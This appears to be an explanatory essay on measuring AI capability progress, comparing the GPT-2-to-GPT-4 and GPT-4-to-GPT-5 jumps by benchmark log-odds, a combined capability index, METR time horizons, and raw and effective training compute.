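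Log-odds undo the S-shaped curve, because ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α(C − D). The three imaginary models have log-odds of −2, 4 and 10 on the easy test and −10, −4 and 2 on the hard one. Both jumps are 6 on both tests, so the tests no longer differ on which jump is larger.

The formula works less well with real scores because it assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, while the floor on MMLU is 25%, the score expected from guessing. Rescaling the scores linearly so that 25% becomes 0% and 100% stays at 100% corrects for guessing, but it changes the answer considerably.

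| How one counts the MMLU jumps | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Second jump compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 11.5 | 42.5 | 3.7 times as large |
| Log-odds | 0.49 | 2.09 | 4.3 times as large |
| Log-odds, corrected for guessing | 1.12 | 2.60 | 2.3 times as large |

The corrected figure is probably the best of the three, but it still relies on GPT-2's score after extra training. It also depends on the curve having exactly this shape, which a few scores can't establish.

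Log-odds also magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. On HumanEval's 164 problems, going from two failures to one raises log-odds as much as starting at 50% and solving 28 more problems. A single badly worded problem could make that difference. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so GPT-3's score of 0% would make its jump to GPT-4 infinitely large. Measuring a finite jump requires an easier test on which GPT-3 gets some questions right, and GPT-4 is already close to a perfect score on many such tests.

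## Can many tests be joined into one scale?

GPT-3 and GPT-4 can be compared without a test that is useful for both if other models connect them. Suppose GPT-3 gets some questions right on an easy test, GPT-4 gets some wrong on a hard one, and several models between them have taken both. Those models' results show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to work out how far apart GPT-3 and GPT-4 are. Ho and colleagues built their capability scores this way, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a regularly updated version of the same scale.

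### How overlapping tests connect models

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which is about seven tests per model and less than a fifth of all possible model-test pairings. They left out any model with three scores or fewer because it would link too few tests. They assumed that scores on every test follow the S-shaped curve, which depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D and the test's steepness α. None of these values is known beforehand, so a computer searches for the set that brings the predicted scores closest to the real ones, measured by squared error with a small penalty on large values.

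Four imaginary models show how the links work.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| Older | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Newer | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Newest | not taken | 88% | 3 |

Let the easy test have a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Log-odds equal α(C − D), so the first three models' log-odds on this test are their capabilities: −1, 1 and 2. The models with capabilities 1 and 2 also took the hard test, where their log-odds are −2 and 0. Their capabilities differ by 1 and their log-odds differ by 2, so the hard test's steepness is 2. Its difficulty is also 2, the capability of the model that scored 50%. The newest model scored 88% on the hard test, which is log-odds of 2, so its capability is 3, one unit above the test's difficulty. It is four units ahead of the oldest model, although the two never took the same test.

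The example had to start by giving one test a difficulty and a steepness, and so does the real method. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, the test about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. One unit is the gain that takes a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande. (WinoGrande offers two answers to each question, so unless someone first corrects the scores for guessing, a capability of 0 is what a coin would achieve.)

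ECI uses different fixed points, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, so one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice of fixed points doesn't affect whether one jump is twice as large as another.

### What the scores are

GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scores 2.65, so GPT-4.5 splits the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 almost in half, into gains of 0.49 and 0.56. The best models' scores rise by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67.

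These figures come from a fit that uses only data from 2023 onwards. Ho and colleagues ran a second fit that added about 100 earlier results. In that fit, text-davinci-001, a later release of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scores 1.01, GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is therefore 0.61, and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 0.99.

That surprised Ho and colleagues, since many people found the second jump less impressive. They suggest that notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, made GPT-5 feel like less of a change. They also warn that the early scores are especially unreliable, because few early models have scores on enough tests.

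### Is GPT-2 on the scale?

Ho and colleagues publish no score for GPT-2. Epoch AI tried to extend ECI backwards by accepting earlier models with as few as three test scores, but found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021. Neither version of the scale therefore measures the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Epoch's error ranges also suggest that adding GPT-2 would not help much. The pre-2023 model on the extended list that is closest to GPT-2 in size is Meta's OPT-1.3B, released in 2022.

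| Model | ECI | Error range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 18 |
| LLaMA-7B (2023) | 91.4 | 65.6 to 100.6 | 35 |
| OPT-1.3B (2022) | 50.3 | 10.2 to 119.3 | 109 |

The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 24 ECI points. If OPT-1.3B stands in for GPT-2, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is about 75 points, or 3.1 times as large. But OPT-1.3B's error range allows a ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 4.8, even ignoring the error in GPT-4's score. Another early model with a handful of low scores would probably have a similarly wide error range.

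The label "GPT-4" also adds some uncertainty because it covers more than one version. The June 2023 version scores 121.9, four points below the March version. That gap is a sixth of the distance to GPT-5, but the error ranges overlap so much that it may just be noise.

### Where the equal steps come from

The freedom to choose a zero and a unit is exactly the freedom an interval scale has, so these scores look like the kind of measurement that allows "another jump of the same size". But the equal spacing depends on writing the S-curve in one particular way. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. The same formula then becomes

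score = A^α / (A^α + B^α).

This predicts exactly the same score for every model on every test, so no amount of test data could favour one version over the other. A also has a natural meaning, as the predicted number of right answers per wrong answer on WinoGrande, and 1/A is the predicted number of wrong answers per right one. The three ways of counting give different sizes for the same jumps.

| How one counts | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second jump compared with first |
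|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in C | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 times as large |
| Gain in right answers per wrong one | 2.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 times as large |
| Fall in wrong answers per right one | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.7 times as large |

Kelvin had the same freedom when he replaced his 1848 temperature scale with the 1854 one, and he chose the one that made the theory of heat simplest. Ho and colleagues can give a similar but weaker reason for their scale, which is that the best models improve along a roughly straight line over time, even though the fit uses no release dates.

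However, Epoch AI later found that the line steepened. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration in their own scores, but their method also detected acceleration, on average, 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Even a real bend in the trend might partly reflect how the scale assigns numbers, because claims about speed, like claims about jumps, require equal steps on the scale. The same applies to AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. METR estimates that progress on AECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can check little of the case for what caused the speedup, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most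 informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Ho and colleagues also tested a curve that stays at 0%, rises in a straight line and then stays at 100%. It fitted about as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. This gives more reason to trust the ranking of models than the distances between them. On the S-curve for WinoGrande, going from 50% to 73% is as large a step as going from 73% to 88%. On the straight line, the second step is only about two-thirds as large as the first. Overlap between tests reduces this problem, since a model near the top of one test is often in the middle of another, where the two curves nearly agree.

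Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that AI capability has no good vertical axis, because every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it. He is right that no one has shown that a unit of C is the same amount of ability everywhere. Still, the scale narrows the range of estimates. The three ways of counting give sizes for the second jump that differ by a factor of five, whereas counting time horizons by ratio or by difference makes it anywhere from 0.9 to 25 times as large as the first.

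### One number for many abilities

Using a single score also means assuming that models that are better at one thing are better at everything. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but they chose one number for simplicity and then checked how well it predicts. On average, it explains 81% of the variation on tests with more than 40 scores and 71% on tests with more than 25.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its capability score predicts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models score above their predictions and several Claude models score below theirs. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that finds two main dimensions in nearly the same data. One is roughly general capability, and the other, which Burnham calls "Claudiness",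 is strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics.

This problem matters because models' mix of skills changes along the scale. The tests that can distinguish weak models, such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag, are mostly about reading and common sense, while those that can distinguish the newest models involve skills such as research mathematics and long programming tasks. Using one scale means counting progress on both kinds of test as the same quantity. That may be roughly right, since models that do well on one kind usually do well on the other. But if a developer puts more effort into code between two generations, the size of the measured jump will depend on how many coding tests Epoch includes.

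The method also gives tests rather arbitrary weights. MMLU's thousands of questions enter as one average. If someone split MMLU in half and entered each half as a separate test, MMLU would count twice, even though no model's answers had changed.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers train their models to do well on famous tests. They compared capability scores from tests that leading developers report with scores from tests they don't report. Scores from the reported tests were only 0.12 higher, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

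### What school tests show about long chains

Education researchers have a similar problem when they want to follow a child's progress in mathematics from age eight to fourteen. No single exam suits both ages, so they put some of the same questions in the tests for neighbouring grades and use those questions to link the tests. This method, called vertical scaling, works fairly well between neighbouring grades. Over many grades, the subject changes from arithmetic to algebra, and the choice of statistical method starts to matter. The gap between strong and weak pupils can even appear to widen with age under one method and narrow under another.

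Errors also build up from link to link. If each link has an independent error of the same size, the total error grows with the square root of the number of links, so nine links have three times the error of one. The total can grow faster than that, because a mistake about one test's steepness stretches or shrinks everything beyond it on the scale. In the imaginary example, if the third model had scored 45% on the hard test instead of 50%, the newest model's capability would rise from 3 to 3.22 even though its own answers stayed the same.

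Language models link tests less reliably than school questions do, because many of their scores come from organisations that run the tests differently. GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag by one method and 22.8% by another. On a test with a steepness of 1, that difference alone equals about 2.6 units of capability, more than twice the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. When a model has several scores on a test, Ho and colleagues take the highest, which helps but can't correct for missing scores.

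The recent part of the chain is more robust. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some of the tests and repeated the fit 100 times, the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the runs. It also changed little when they used a different test to define the zero and the unit, or changed how many scores a model needed to be included.

This is good evidence that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 does not depend on a few favorable tests. It is weak evidence for the years from 2019 to 2022, when there were hardly any links to drop. The scale is also weak at the very top, where Ho and colleagues think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests because few models have scored well on them yet.

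### Counting in human working time

The Lexile scale for reading ties an abstract test score to something outside the test, so that the number means more to people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes it as the same idea as Lexile, with human working time as the outside quantity.

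METR times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits an S-curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time.

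The curve also gives an 80% horizon, but it is not independent of the 50% horizon. METR (2026) notes that a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit both short and long tasks well.

GPT-2 does have a time horizon. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, the figures are:

| Model | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.04 minutes (about 2 seconds) | 0.00 to 0.13 minutes |
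| GPT-3 | 0.15 minutes (9 seconds) | 0.07 to 0.25 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 67 to 271 minutes |

The horizon grew roughly 130-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 2.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.4 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In orders of magnitude, the first jump is about one and a half times as large as the second. But the lower end of GPT-2's error range rounds to zero, so there is no clear upper limit on the first jump. METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a new collection of tasks but left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because those models would have needed significant changes to the software through which models use tools.

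Equal ratios of human time are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in this flat stretch, compared with about a fifth of those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If their curve is right, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is smaller than its 25-fold rise suggests. However, the flat stretch may be specific to these tasks and not apply to 2-to-30-minute work in general.

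#### Limits at the long end

The horizon now has a ceiling problem too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks, and the human times for many of the longest ones were only guesses. The horizons are also hard to extrapolate. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four different growth curves fit the past horizons about equally well but give very different forecasts.

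METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), along with METR's own capability index, the MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose human times are again estimates. Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A model may therefore have a horizon of many hours on programming that a computer can check and a far shorter one on research planning, and averaging the two would hide the difference.

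In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) looked at errors in the times people take to complete the tasks. METR treats each time as exact, though many rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual engineers differ, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

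This is fairly good news for anyone who measures jumps as ratios, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out, though one that grows with task length would not. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which the public data can't rule out. Those engineers would have finished sooner than typical ones, making the longest horizons, and the later jumps, look too small.

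### Converting capability into hours

Ho and colleagues connect the two yardsticks with a formula, in which C is the capability score:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

They fitted it to a random sample of about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The constant 4.58 cancels in the ratio of two horizons, so the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gap of 1.05 corresponds to an increase of exp(3.69 × 1.05), or about 48-fold. The increase in METR's direct measurements is 25-fold.

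| | From the formula | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Ratio | 48 | 25 |

Each prediction is well within the error range of METR's measurement. But the first is too low and the second too high, so the predicted jump is nearly twice the measured one. The disagreement is milder in orders of magnitude, with a predicted jump of 1.7 and a measured jump of 1.4. Part of the difference may come from the reasoning setting, which was high for GPT-5's capability score and medium for its horizon.

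Running the formula backwards converts GPT-2's horizon of 0.04 minutes into a capability of 0.37, which would make the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 about 1.2 times as large as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, the same method puts GPT-3 at 0.73, while its own test scores put it at 1.01. That error of 0.28 is almost half of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and GPT-2 is even further from the models to which Ho and colleagues fitted the formula. The ratio of the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump to the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump was 3.1 with OPT-1.3B as a stand-in for GPT-2 and 1.5 with the measured horizons, so even the central estimates differ by a factor of more than two and a half.

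## How many orders of magnitude of compute does the jump contain?

GPT-4 used about 3.7 orders of magnitude more raw training compute than GPT-2, with an error of probably less than one order of magnitude. Compute avoids most of the problems with test scores, because an arithmetic operation was the same in 2019 as in 2023. But raw compute leaves out improvements in training methods. When forecasters convert those improvements into compute too, the size of the jump depends on how they do the conversion.

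### Estimating the raw compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it processed in training, anyone can estimate the compute with the approximation

C ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, according to *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, so the total is 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

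GPT-2's training compute is harder to estimate because OpenAI didn't publish how many times it ran the model over its training text. The 40 gigabytes of text come to roughly 10 billion tokens, so one pass by the 1.5-billion-parameter model would take 9 × 10^19 FLOP. The figure of 4 × 10^21 in *Situational Awareness* would require about 44 passes. Twenty passes would give 1.8 × 10^21, and a hundred would give 9 × 10^21.

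For a model as secret as GPT-4, researchers can work from the hardware instead, as Epoch AI's *Large scale AI models* explains:

C = chips × top speed of each chip × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, puts xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based partly on how long xAI used a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, so 120 days at 45% utilisation would give roughly that total. At 30% utilisation, the total would be 3.1 × 10^26.

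The same table gives GPT-4 as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is in the middle of Aschenbrenner's range.

| Model | Disclosed by OpenAI | Inferred by outsiders | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | parameters, size of the text | number of passes | 4 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | parameters, tokens | only the total | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | neither | everything | 2.1 × 10^25 (range 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25) |

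By the central estimates, GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, an increase of 3.7 OOMs. The increase was 1.9 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1.8 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, both close to OpenAI's convention of a hundredfold increase per generation. With Aschenbrenner's range for GPT-4, the total increase is between 3.3 and 4.0 OOMs. If we also allow for anywhere from 20 to 100 passes over the data in GPT-2's training, the range widens to between 2.9 and 4.3.

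Measured in orders of magnitude, the jump is known to within about a fifth of its size, even though the ratio itself is uncertain by a factor of 25. This is far more precise than the estimate from the combined test scores.

Estimates for some later models have a more serious problem. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure that Epoch inferred from the model's test scores. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a database, but nobody can use the figure to test whether more compute brings more ability, because Epoch assumed that it does when making the estimate.

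### Converting better methods into compute

To count a better method as effective compute, forecasters need to know how much compute it saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines this gain as a function *f*, where the new method with compute C/*f*(C) matches the old method with compute C. A model trained with the new method on C/*f*(C) compute therefore has an effective compute of C.

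If *f* is constant, the conversion is easy. With a gain of 3, effective compute is three times raw compute at every scale. On a graph of ability against the logarithm of compute, the two methods appear as parallel lines, and the horizontal distance between them shows the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this picture to explain the idea, but warns that the lines may not be parallel.

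The best-known estimate of the gain is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results from about 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on predicting the text of Wikipedia articles and a standard collection called Penn Treebank. They then fitted a formula in which loss depends on model size and data:

L = E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β,

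where E is the lowest possible loss and the other letters are constants. To allow for better methods, they replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the year of publication, as if every model released later were larger and had more text than it really did. The growth rates of effective size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

The paper's preferred estimate is that better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Raw compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

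GPT-4 came out 49 months after GPT-2. At one doubling every 8.4 months, better methods would have added 1.8 OOMs to the jump (1.0 to 3.3 across the range of doubling times). Adding the 3.7 OOMs of raw compute gives 5.5 OOMs of effective compute, which is within Aschenbrenner's range of 4.5 to 6. However, this estimate applies an eleven-year average to two particular models. Most of the gain from better methods probably came after GPT-3, since the same paper attributes only about 7% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to better methods, and the rest to more parameters and data.

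The average itself is open to doubt, because no model in the data directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold and because the formula assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result badly, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

#### Estimates from newer models

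In 2025, Ho and colleagues made a second estimate using the combined capability scores in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks". They modelled a score as

C = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much the score rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the method. To separate the two, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used the same method at several sizes, so any difference in score should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing one by the other gives a yearly gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold.

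The result is very sensitive to *k*. The Llama 3.1 family's *k* of 0.12 gives about 20-fold a year, while Llama 2's *k* of 0.20 gives 4-fold. Across the families, the ranges run from 1-fold to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates even faster progress, with a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold, including post-training. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute from 2023 to 2025. Anson Ho, who led the research behind both earlier estimates, now guesses about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

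Over 49 months, these rates would make very different contributions to the jump:

| Evidence | Gain per year | Gain over 49 months |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 OOMs |
| Combined test scores, mostly 2023 to 2025 | 6-fold | 3.2 OOMs |
| Ho's current guess | 10-fold | 4.1 OOMs |
| Most efficient models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 4.9 to 7.3 OOMs |

Only the first row uses data from the years of the jump. The others apply a recent rate to 2019–2023, and there is a good reason not to do that. The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.61 on the combined scale, which is worth 1.6 OOMs of effective compute with a *k* of 0.168. But raw compute alone rose by 1.8 OOMs between those models, so better methods would have made a slightly negative contribution, which can't be right. The early scores are unreliable, and perhaps the Llama models' *k* doesn't apply to GPT-3,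 but either way the conversion fails for the models that forecasters want to measure.

A simple comparison nonetheless suggests that the gains are real and large. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2- to 5-fold per year from this and other GPT models.

Much of the gain may come from better data, such as carefully filtered text or text written by another model, and not from better algorithms in the usual sense. This makes effective compute harder to define. A small model trained on a large model's output, a technique called distillation, may need very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. But distillation could not have produced the large model, so multiplying a developer's whole compute budget by thirty would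 overstate its effective compute.

### When the gain depends on scale

The strongest objection to a single figure for effective compute is that many improvements help more at larger scales. If so, *f* changes with scale, and no single number converts a better method into an equivalent amount of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models. They replaced individual parts of a modern transformer, the type of network behind every GPT model, with older ones. Most of the modern parts each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. All the changes together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, while multiplying the separate savings would predict a factor of 21.7.

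Next they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how loss fell as compute rose. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. In the curves they fitted, the loss above its floor falls as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is compute. Because these exponents differ, the gain from using a transformer grows with compute, as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

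All the improvements considered give a combined 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM when extrapolated to the typical compute of notable models in 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms. By contrast, modern transformers and transformers with several 2017-style parts improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

This is good evidence that gains can depend on scale, but the large totals are uncertain. Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at around 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, about five OOMs below the scales they draw conclusions about. The researchers' own checks support this objection. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the 3,360-fold total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even when the curves must match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP.

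GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs isn't part of the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump either. A more relevant change is how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model found that size and data should grow in equal proportion.

Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the gain from this switch at any scale. It gives about 3-fold at GPT-2's compute, about 11-fold at GPT-3's, and about 60-fold at GPT-4's. But the formula assumes that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and OpenAI didn't. The rule would have given GPT-3 about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, instead of the 175 billion and 300 billion it had. For the real GPT-3, the same loss formula gives a gain of only about 3-fold. If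 OpenAI had kept GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters up to GPT-4's compute, the gain from switching there would be about 4-fold instead of 60-fold.

So even at a fixed scale, the answer depends on which method counts as the "old method." Four-fold is 0.6 OOMs and 60-fold is 1.8, a difference of 1.2 OOMs from a single change.

### One jump with two sizes

A simplified example shows how scale alone can give the same jump two sizes. In this example, GPT-2 used an old method with 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-4 used a new one with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the methods differ by a single improvement. The improvement is worth a 2-fold increase in compute at GPT-2's level of ability and a 30-fold increase at GPT-4's.

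| Counted in | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-method compute | 4 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^26 | 150,000-fold (5.2 OOMs) |
| New-method compute | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^25 | 10,000-fold (4.0 OOMs) |

In the first row, the old method would need 30 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-4. In the second, the new method could have matched GPT-2 with half of GPT-2's compute. Both rows are correct, but they disagree because the first measures the jump in the old method's compute and the second measures it in the new method's. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree for the same reason, since each measures temperature by the expansion of a different liquid.

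The disagreement matters most when a forecaster mixes the two scales. The past jump was 5.2 OOMs in old-method compute but 4.0 in new-method compute. A forecaster who waits for developers to add 5.2 OOMs of new-method compute is therefore waiting for 1.2 OOMs more than the first jump took. At half an OOM a year, the forecast would be more than two years late. If the improvement keeps gaining value at the same pace, each new OOM of raw compute is worth about 1.3 OOMs on the old scale. A forecaster who uses the old scale throughout would then expect the next jump to take about 3.9 OOMs of raw compute, almost the same as the 4.0 on the new scale.

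Gundlach and colleagues give a more extreme, hypothetical case, in which a series of ever larger models all use the same modern method, a mixture-of-experts transformer, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The method's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because the models get bigger, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in a period with no new algorithms.

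This distorts real estimates more when the measurements are further apart. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's method, not with a very old one. In its made-up example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the previous year's method would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train with the new method at the previous year's compute of 10^25. The old method would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that, a 2.5-fold gain. The two answers are close because compute only tripled between the two years, whereas it rose about 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

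### Most 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 operations

Raw compute became a much worse guide to ability after GPT-4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates have typically been too high. The 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

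The upper limit of 10^26 is only about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, or 0.7 OOMs. In raw compute, most of the year's Claude models are therefore ahead of GPT-4 by less than a fifth of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But by METR's measurements, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 130 times as long as GPT-4's, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Anthropic hasn't said which models are under the limit, though a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Opus 4.6 is. The limit applies only to most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

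If outside estimates of the compute used in recent training runs are too high, estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on them are probably too low, because the models would have reached the same scores with less compute than the researchers assumed. Inferring compute from test scores is also risky, because when methods improve faster than expected, the higher scores can be wrongly attributed to a larger training run.

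Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that compute tracks the pace of the frontier less accurately than outsiders expect, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic has recommended since June lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. A fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so a threshold that once caught only the strongest models starts to miss some of them.

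These disclosures also count against the most pessimistic reading of Gundlach and colleagues, that better methods deliver large gains only while compute keeps growing quickly. Their study stops in 2023 and doesn't test data or post-training, which may have produced many of the later gains. But 10^26 FLOP is still an enormous training run, and Anthropic's results don't show that the same methods would work as well at GPT-2's scale. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

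Raw compute remains a good unit for questions about hardware. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates how many GPT-4-sized training runs a data centre could complete in a month, and expects one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Readers can interpret that figure without knowing how capable the resulting models would be.

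### Is effective compute still the best common currency?

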